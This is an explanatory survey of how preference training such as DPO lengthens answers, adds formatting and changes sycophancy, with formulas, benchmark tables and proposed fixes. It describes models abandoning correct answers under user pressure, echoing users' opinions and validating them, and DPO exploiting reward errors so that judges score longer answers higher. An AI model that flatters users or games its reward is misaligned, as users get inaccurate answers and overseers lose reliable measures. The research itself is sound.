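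Reducing a model's sycophancy does not reliably make it refuse the right requests. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) reduced by 62% the sycophancy that one model had learned in supervised fine-tuning, but its refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms.

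## Effects on length and formatting

After preference training, models often write longer answers and use more bold type, lists and emoji. Annotators in most datasets favour long, formatted answers, but the increase in length and formatting is often much larger than their preferences seem to explain.

### Answers twice as long

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human comparisons. Chosen answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the HH-RLHF dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. They ran DPO with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each model. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and were longer when $\beta$ was smaller.

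Fine-tuning could cause much of this increase by amplifying a slight preference for longer answers. Suppose each extra token adds a small reward $c$, and the lengths of answers to the same prompt have variance $s^2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, chosen answers are then longer than rejected ones by about $cs^2$ on average. The best policy lengthens answers by about $cs^2/\beta$, the same gap divided by $\beta$. For the dialogues, a gap of 3.9 tokens becomes 8 extra tokens at $\beta = 0.5$, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05, the last of which would double the length. This rough estimate is too low at $\beta = 0.1$, where answers had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

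Park and colleagues attribute the longer answers of DPO models to extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the models' own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits errors in the implicit reward outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a faulty reward model.

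However, that correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because long answers tend to have high implicit rewards regardless of why they are long. The KL divergence is never negative, so each additional token in a model's own answers raises the implicit reward on average.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the loss itself. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, so it can grow with length. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, the sum is 2 for a 100-token answer and 0.8 for a 40-token answer. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen answers and learns too much from them. The claim that it learns too much from them is less certain, because a larger margin also reduces a pair's weight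 in later updates.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained Tülu 2 13B on each. The model trained to prefer longer answers averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks, and the one trained to prefer shorter answers averaged 40.6. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the two models scored 37.9 and 6.0 respectively. The two sets also differ in content, but when the second model was trained on the same pairs with a loss that corrects for length, its average rose to 49.7, so length seems to have caused most of the drop.

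### Taking length out of the loss

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual margin. As in reward shaping for refusals, the extra term changes how much each pair counts. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 40 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.50, and one whose chosen answer is 40 tokens shorter starts with 0.60. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

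The length term kept answers much closer to their original length. At the same $\beta$, it made no statistically significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the chosen ones in the dataset. When models with answers of equal length were compared, those with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. They could use a lower $\beta$, while ordinary DPO needed a $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep answers that short, which also limited what else the model could learn.

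Lu and colleagues' own method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 40, it uses all 40 of the rejected answer's log-ratios and a random 40 of the chosen answer's. The margin becomes

$$\beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t})}$$

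where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of $\min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ positions, and each token's probability still depends on the prompt and all the earlier tokens.

The third remedy divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

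SimPO also averages over tokens, but without a reference model. The Tülu 3 team chose the averaged form of DPO, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it for OLMo 2 with $\beta = 5$. Averaging in effect divides $\beta$ by the answer's length, which gives the usual 0.1 for an answer of 50 tokens but 0.01 for one of 500, so the averaged loss constrains the model much less on long answers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also uses the averaged loss for several models, but its description of DPO as "inherently length-normalized" is not true of the original loss, which sums over tokens.

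### Judges that like long answers

Most of these experiments use GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. A model could therefore improve its score just by writing more.

This may explain why DPO often seems to finish learning very early. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate in the first tenth of a pass through the training data, just after its answers became much longer, and then stopped improving. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long.

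AlpacaEval 2 reports *length-controlled win rates*, which are meant to correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. A regression predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer and how much longer it is than the competing answer. The corrected score is the win rate that the regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of this to length. The remaining 0.11 gives a corrected win rate of about 53%.

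LMArena's *style control* applies the same idea to people's votes. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $z$ contains an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ contains the estimated effect of each on votes. The site ranks models by $s$. Both corrections rest on correlations. If better models also write longer answers because they include more useful detail, the regression can attribute some of that quality to style. It also doesn't adjust for anything left out of $z$. Findeis and colleagues mention that LMArena later developed a separate control for sentiment.

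Lu and colleagues report both kinds of win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for Tülu 2 13B. The last two columns show results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they trained on the same data.

| Training | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: length-controlled | Tülu 2: tokens | Llama 3: length-controlled | Llama 3: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 10.0 | 262 | 22.9 | 421 |
| DPO | 10.7 | 15.0 | 372 | 23.2 | 422 |
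| DPO with length term | 7.5 | 13.4 | 250 | 27.4 | 377 |
| DPO averaged per token | 9.2 | 14.5 | 283 | – | – |
| SamPO | 11.8 | 17.6 | 339 | 32.0 | 375 |

The averaged version in this table multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers to keep the margin on its usual scale.

DPO made Tülu 2's answers 42% longer, but most of the improvement remained after correcting for length, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 5.6 without the correction. The same is true of OLMo 3 Instruct 7B, whose length-controlled score Ettinger and colleagues report as 21.8 before DPO and 43.3 after it. The remedies are harder to rank. The length term helped Llama 3 but reduced DPO's gain on Tülu 2. SamPO did best on both models, though its inventors ran the comparison.

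SamPO does not always produce shorter answers than DPO. With Pythia on HH-RLHF, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's averaged 250, but on Reddit summaries SamPO's were longer (70 tokens against 54). The Pythia experiments also show that GPT-4, as a judge, does not always favour longer answers. A model trained with SimPO wrote dialogue answers that averaged only 15 tokens and were sometimes just "Sure!", but GPT-4 judged them better than the starting model's answers 79% of the time.

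Human ratings give some independent support. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators mark a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as acceptable or incorrect on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play tasks. On average, 70.0% were acceptable before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. DPO made the model slightly worse at role-play.

### Bold type, tables and emoji

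The same thing happens with formatting, where it is easier to isolate. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with fixed numbers of bold section headings. The original model wrote 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
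| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings moved it towards using three. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two made it turn almost every word into a heading, although no training answer had more than three. A preference pair shows which direction is better, but not where to stop. Real data are less extreme because the answers also differ in other ways, but a small, consistent difference in length could have a similar effect.

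Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a realistic dataset, and searched its answers for bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. The model picked up all of these during DPO. They then tried to suppress one at a time. Reward shaping and leaving the tokens that carry the style out of the loss generally brought the rates closest to those before DPO, with little drop in accuracy.

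However, suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others too. For example, a detector trained to recognise bold type responded to formatted text in general. Detectors built from a sparse autoencoder were more specific but removed less of the formatting. A developer who wants to keep tables but remove emoji may therefore find it easier to edit the preference pairs.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

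Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, visitors to LMArena were voting on a different, experimental version, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. LMArena's operators later released a set of the experimental version's answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had a language model compare each pair of answers.

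The arena version, which voters judged, was more verbose than the public version people could download in at least 97% of pairs, used more bold and italic type in at least 96% and sounded more enthusiastic in at least 95%. It was also less formal and somewhat worse at following a requested output format. These are largely the differences one would expect from training on LMArena votes, which favour structured formatting and verbosity. The comparison can't show how Meta trained the arena version, or how many of its votes were due to style.

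### Whether preference training still lengthens answers

Newer measurements have found effects in both directions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a Russian company built for its internal applications. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares a dozen losses on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

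| Source | Starting model and test | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsymboi and colleagues | Qwen3 8B after SFT, Russian Arena-Hard | 1,388 | 2,064 | +49% |
| Tsymboi and colleagues | Qwen3 8B after SFT, company requests | 308 | 384 | +25% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | SFT model, Arena-Hard | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 580 | 533 | −8% |

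The starting model probably matters a lot. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through RLHF and DPO, and its answers did not get longer in Lu and colleagues' experiment either. The SFT model in the third row began with very long answers, and its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5% as they got shorter, so the judge can't have been rewarding length alone. Adding Park and colleagues' length term in that experiment shortened the answers further, to 731 tokens, but the win rate was only 28.7%.

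Preference data often still favour longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that in a fifth of the pairs they made for OLMo 3 Instruct, the chosen answer was longer by more than about 540 tokens. Larger models write longer answers, and GPT judges pick longer ones. *AMaPO* (2025), which applies an extra margin only to pairs that the model still orders wrongly, produced answers up to 203 tokens shorter than SimPO's. Applying the margin to correctly ordered pairs as well made the answers much longer, presumably because the model keeps learning from those pairs that longer is better.

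Rebalancing the data does not always shorten answers much. Tsymboi and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with short chosen answers, but the average answer fell only from 2,064 to 2,010 tokens. Reinforcement learning with a reward model was worse at first, because the model began to generate extra questions and answers to them. They fixed this by penalising answers that were long compared with a larger model's answer to the same prompt, and by raising the KL penalty tenfold. Answers then averaged 1,220 tokens, which was shorter than before any preference training, and scored slightly higher than DPO's.

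For OLMo 3 Instruct, a stricter filter on the preference pairs was enough to make answers much shorter. Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. DPO on the filtered data lowered scores in mathematics, where writing out more steps helps, but the team accepted that loss for the sake of usability, because they nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. After the final reinforcement learning stage, however, the model that had started with shorter answers did better overall. The team guesses that a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage left a concise model more room to reason.

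## Effects on sycophancy

Preference training has made some models more sycophantic and others less. The outcome depends on the kind of sycophancy, who or what produced the preference pairs, and how a user words an objection.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

The easiest kind of sycophancy to score is giving up a correct answer under pressure. Blank and colleagues had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, and then had a simulated user object. They chose questions that all 49 models and checkpoints in the study answered correctly, so any change made the answer wrong. Their main measure averages over 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again", none of which proposes another answer. The wording of the objection can make a large difference. After DPO, one objection never led OLMo 3 7B to change its answer, while another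 did so 92% of the time. The models could reply only with a letter, so they could not defend an answer or admit doubt.

Yang and colleagues tested the same kind of sycophancy with a benchmark called SycEval, using 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. The simulated user always proposes a specific wrong answer, sometimes with a claim to be an expert, an invented explanation or a fake citation. Half of these challenges come before the question, and half come after the model's answer. The models write full answers, which a language model grades.

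A set of test questions from Anthropic measures a different behaviour, echoing the user's opinions. In each question, an invented user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Most of these questions have no agreed answer. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, and 50% is neutral.

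The third kind, often called social sycophancy, is protecting the user's self-image. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures this with requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o marks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The final version of OLMo 3 7B validated the user in 89% of its answers to the advice questions, compared with 19% for human respondents. The right rate is less clear here, since comforting someone is not a mistake in the way that abandoning a correct answer is.

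A model can have one sycophantic habit without the others. When Blank and colleagues instructed an OLMo 3 checkpoint to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree, it abandoned correct answers only 0.8 percentage points more often. Telling it to yield to social pressure raised that rate by 16 points.

### From raters' preferences to a reward for agreement

The claim that preference data favour sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants and looked for a cause in the preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding doesn't show how much training changes a model's sycophancy, or how sycophantic the model already was. Many later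 papers nevertheless repeated that preference training causes sycophancy, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update made this easy to believe.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a lean produces a reward for agreement. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $y_1$ be an answer that endorses it and $y_0$ one that corrects it, both drawn from the starting model. Their measure of labeller bias is the average log-odds that people prefer the endorsement:

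$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{p(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - p(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are unlimited votes, the fitted reward is higher on average for endorsements exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the choices don't follow that model, $B(x)$ has to be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

$B(x)$ can be negative even when most votes favour agreement. Suppose that 90% of the endorsements are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.6$, or about −0.09. Training could still increase agreement, because the average reward gives the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would drop the grovelling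 answers and write many more of the mild ones.

Labeller bias in this sense favours whatever the user already thinks, so it can be positive for people on both sides of the same argument. Giving both sides equal space in a dataset doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find a supportive answer kinder even if they don't share the user's belief, or may share the misconception themselves. If shared misconceptions contribute much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on LMArena and in most chat products.

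They offer this as a conjecture, and the figures from Findeis and colleagues given earlier fit it only loosely. Agreeing with a user's factual mistake made an answer more likely to win on LMArena and less likely to win in MultiPref, where annotators rate answers to prompts they did not write. But it also made an answer slightly less likely to win in PRISM, where participants rate answers to their own prompts. The datasets differ in many other ways too.

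Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but they favoured the endorsements on roughly 30% to 40%, where training against them would reward agreement. The score gaps could be different for answers that a model writes without such instructions.

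### The agreement penalty

The same paper proposes subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In this reference's notation, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from becoming more common on a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for answers with and without the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to ordinary RLHF's result.

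In the earlier example, a behaviour rose from 30% of answers to 87% at $\beta = 0.1$, although its average reward was −0.04. There $m_1/m_0$ is about 15, so a penalty of 0.27 keeps the share at 30%. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have concluded that no penalty was needed.

The penalty only prevents preference training from making a model more sycophantic; it does not reduce sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Users often only imply their beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

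### How OLMo 3 learned to back down

In Blank and colleagues' main test, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after DPO. The final reinforcement learning barely changed this rate. They also repeated DPO separately on each large part of the preference data. Training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge from a pool of models raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Training on the delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, raised it to 38.1%.

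The pairs contain no obvious source of this behaviour. Only 4% contain more than one turn of conversation, and the team found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. In all 11, both answers accept the correction. A language model scored every pair for agreement, using Shapira and colleagues' definition, and marked it in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

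The agreement penalty would therefore do very little here. Derived in the same way as Park and colleagues' length term, it would add $\lambda(A_w - A_l)$ to the margin in the DPO loss, where $A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The two answers clearly differ in agreement in fewer than 4% of the pairs, and where the belief is false, the preferred answer is nearly always already the one that corrects it.

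Blank and colleagues look for the cause in the models that wrote the answers, since nothing else determines the labels in delta learning. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the chosen and the rejected model give an answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $y_1$ is the chosen answer of the two is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

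This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $\log(p_C/p_R)$. The reward is high for anything that the strong model does much more often than the weak one, even if the strong model seldom does it. A habit that appears in 5% of the strong model's answers and 0.5% of the weak model's gets the same reward as one that appears in 50% and 5%.

The team therefore predicted that the trained model's sycophancy would follow the logarithm of the ratio of its two teachers' sycophancy rates. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy. The table gives results for some of these models, all trained from the same checkpoint, which had a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

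| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
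| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The result in the first row is hard to explain as imitation, because the trained model abandons its answers almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its teachers. Reversing the labels on the same pairs nearly eliminates this behaviour.

The log-ratio can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 14B and 4B are about equally sycophantic, so it should hardly matter which of them writes the chosen answers, but the two trained models ended with sycophancy rates of 24.5% and 6.6%. In most of the pairs, the larger teacher is also more sycophantic, so something else that comes with size could be affecting the trained model. The OLMo 2 pair is some evidence against that, because the smaller model is more sycophantic there and the trained model's behaviour matched the teacher's sycophancy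 rather than its size.

Supervised training on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, well below DPO. The six other losses tested gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, but the highest figure, for APO-down, is unreliable because almost half of that model's replies contained no readable answer. ORPO reached 44.1% even though it is mostly supervised training with a small preference term. Either a little contrast between answers has a large effect, or ORPO's higher learning rate contributed to the increase.

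The signal also seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Tracing the behaviour through the model's activations had found the pairs behind lost refusals in OLMo 2, but removing the 60,000 pairs this method ranked highest for sycophancy left the rate about the same. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method picked as most likely to teach yielding gave a rate at most 3 points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs. The rate rose steadily with the size of random samples of the delta-learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

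### Three models and three tests

Yang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They followed OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B through every stage of training and measured all three kinds of sycophancy. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the preference stage.

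Both teams tested the same released checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Each cell gives the rate in per cent after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning.

| Test | Team | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User objects without naming another answer | Blank | 12.5, 31.6, 33.0 | 11.4, 7.0, 5.3 |
| User names a wrong option | Blank | 97.5, 96.7, 94.5 | 71.4, 61.2, 65.7 |
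| User argues for a wrong answer (SycEval) | Yang | 60.5, 63.8, 67.9 | 50.9, 45.1, 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions | Yang | 79.6, 81.8, 93.5 | 84.8, 92.0, 93.5 |
| Protecting self-image (ELEPHANT) | Yang | 83.9, 87.9, 86.8 | 74.5, 73.7, 74.0 |

The two teams' results conflict much less when compared in this table. Both teams found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer, and that it changed OLMo 3 very little when the user named a wrong answer. The large increase appears only when the user objects without naming an alternative, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

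OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time when the user named a wrong option, so that rate had little room to rise. Tülu 3's rate had more room, but it fell from 71.4% to 59.7% when Blank and colleagues retrained the model on delta-learning answers from the two Qwen models, even though its rate under plain objections rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. These pairs seem to make a model quicker to doubt its own answer without making it quicker to accept the user's. This would explain why SycEval shows so little effect, but neither team tested it directly.

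The source of the pairs explains another part. Tülu 3's original pairs came from many models and a GPT judge, while about half of OLMo 3's came from the two Qwen models. OLMo 3 is also the only one of Yang and colleagues' three models whose score rose on all three benchmarks after preference training. Some of SmolLM3's preference pairs come from the same two Qwen models, yet its SycEval rate fell from 53.4% to 48.0%. This may not be an exception, because those pairs train its reasoning mode, which the team switched off for the test.

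Some large changes also do not show in the averages. On the Reddit posts, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the user 13.6 points more often and avoid direct guidance 18.1 points more often, but accept the user's framing 17.2 points less often. The ELEPHANT average in the table excludes the last two figures.

### What remains in conflict

The two papers draw general conclusions that can't both be true. DPO reduced sycophancy on Tülu 3's original pairs and on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed, so its effect depends on what the pairs favour. This contradicts Blank and colleagues' description of sycophancy as "a feature of the method itself". For OLMo 3 under plain objections, 19 of the 31.6 points appeared during DPO, which makes preference training the primary cause in that case, contrary to Yang and colleagues' general conclusion that it is not.

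The figure of 92% also understates the importance of the preference stage, because a model with no leaning would score 50% on the opinion questions, not zero. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above 50% after supervised fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so by this measure 83% of the sycophancy it showed after DPO was present before that stage. DPO also accounts for over a third of the rise from the base model's score of 72.1% to the score after DPO.

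Yang and colleagues offer a second line of evidence for their conclusion. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from other answers to the opinion questions, and measured how strongly each training dataset activates it. Supervised and preference examples activated it about equally, but the training data contained 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples. The number of examples is a doubtful measure of influence, though, because preference fine-tuning trains a model on the difference between two answers. In all three models, the chosen answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

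It is also unclear what the direction measures. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school mathematics problems about invented people such as "Mr. Johnson", which have no obvious connection to flattery. Pushing OLMo 3's activations along the direction, at the layer used for this scoring, barely increased sycophancy in its open-ended answers.

Even if most sycophancy comes from supervised fine-tuning, preference training may be an indirect cause, because much of the supervised data consists of outputs from commercial models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

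Neither account explains all the results. On SycEval, DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers in mathematics (from 46.9% to 53.5%) but less likely to do so in medicine (from 86.7% to 82.2%). Within OLMo 3's training, the largest increase in echoed opinions came from the final reinforcement learning rather than from DPO. Nobody has shown why training on Qwen3 32B's ordinary answers, to prompts unrelated to being challenged, should make another model more likely to back down.

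### Using preference pairs against sycophancy

OLMo 3 became worse at holding on to a correct answer even though its preference data include the obvious kind of training example against sycophancy, with more than 3,000 pairs in which the chosen answer corrects a user's false belief and the rejected one endorses it. Pairs about one kind of sycophancy evidently don't prevent another, at least when they make up little more than 1% of the data.

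Choosing different teachers has a much larger effect, but it can reduce accuracy. The model trained on the Qwen3 pairs with reversed labels abandoned only 0.6% of its answers, but its MMLU score fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that fall is an artefact of the 16-token limit, which the model often reached before naming an option because it had picked up a wordy style. Among answers that named an option, accuracy fell from about 57% to 50%. The model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option.

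Training does less damage when the teachers are closer in ability. With Qwen3 4B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 14B's as rejected, sycophancy under plain objections roughly halved, and accuracy among readable answers stayed at about 57%. But when the user named a wrong option, the model still accepted it 94% of the time. A developer who trains toward the weaker model's answers also gives up the main purpose of delta learning, which is to make the model better at everything else.

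Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by having a judge select them from a large pool. This seems sensible, although OLMo 3's own judged pairs still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%.

Training a model to keep its answers when users disagree can also make it ignore users who are right. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on Blank and colleagues' test, even though users couldn't correct it. SycEval tests for this by also challenging wrong answers with the right one. The next table shows how often models changed right and wrong answers when challenged, before and after preference training.

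| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% to 45.1% | 70.0% to 78.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% to 48.0% | 77.1% to 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% to 63.8% | 76.4% to 71.2% |

Only Tülu 3 improved both at rejecting users' mistakes and at accepting help with its own. SmolLM3 became somewhat less likely to change its answers in general, which would look like progress on a test that measured only sycophancy. Preference training made OLMo 3 slightly more likely to accept a user's mistake and less likely to accept help with its own.
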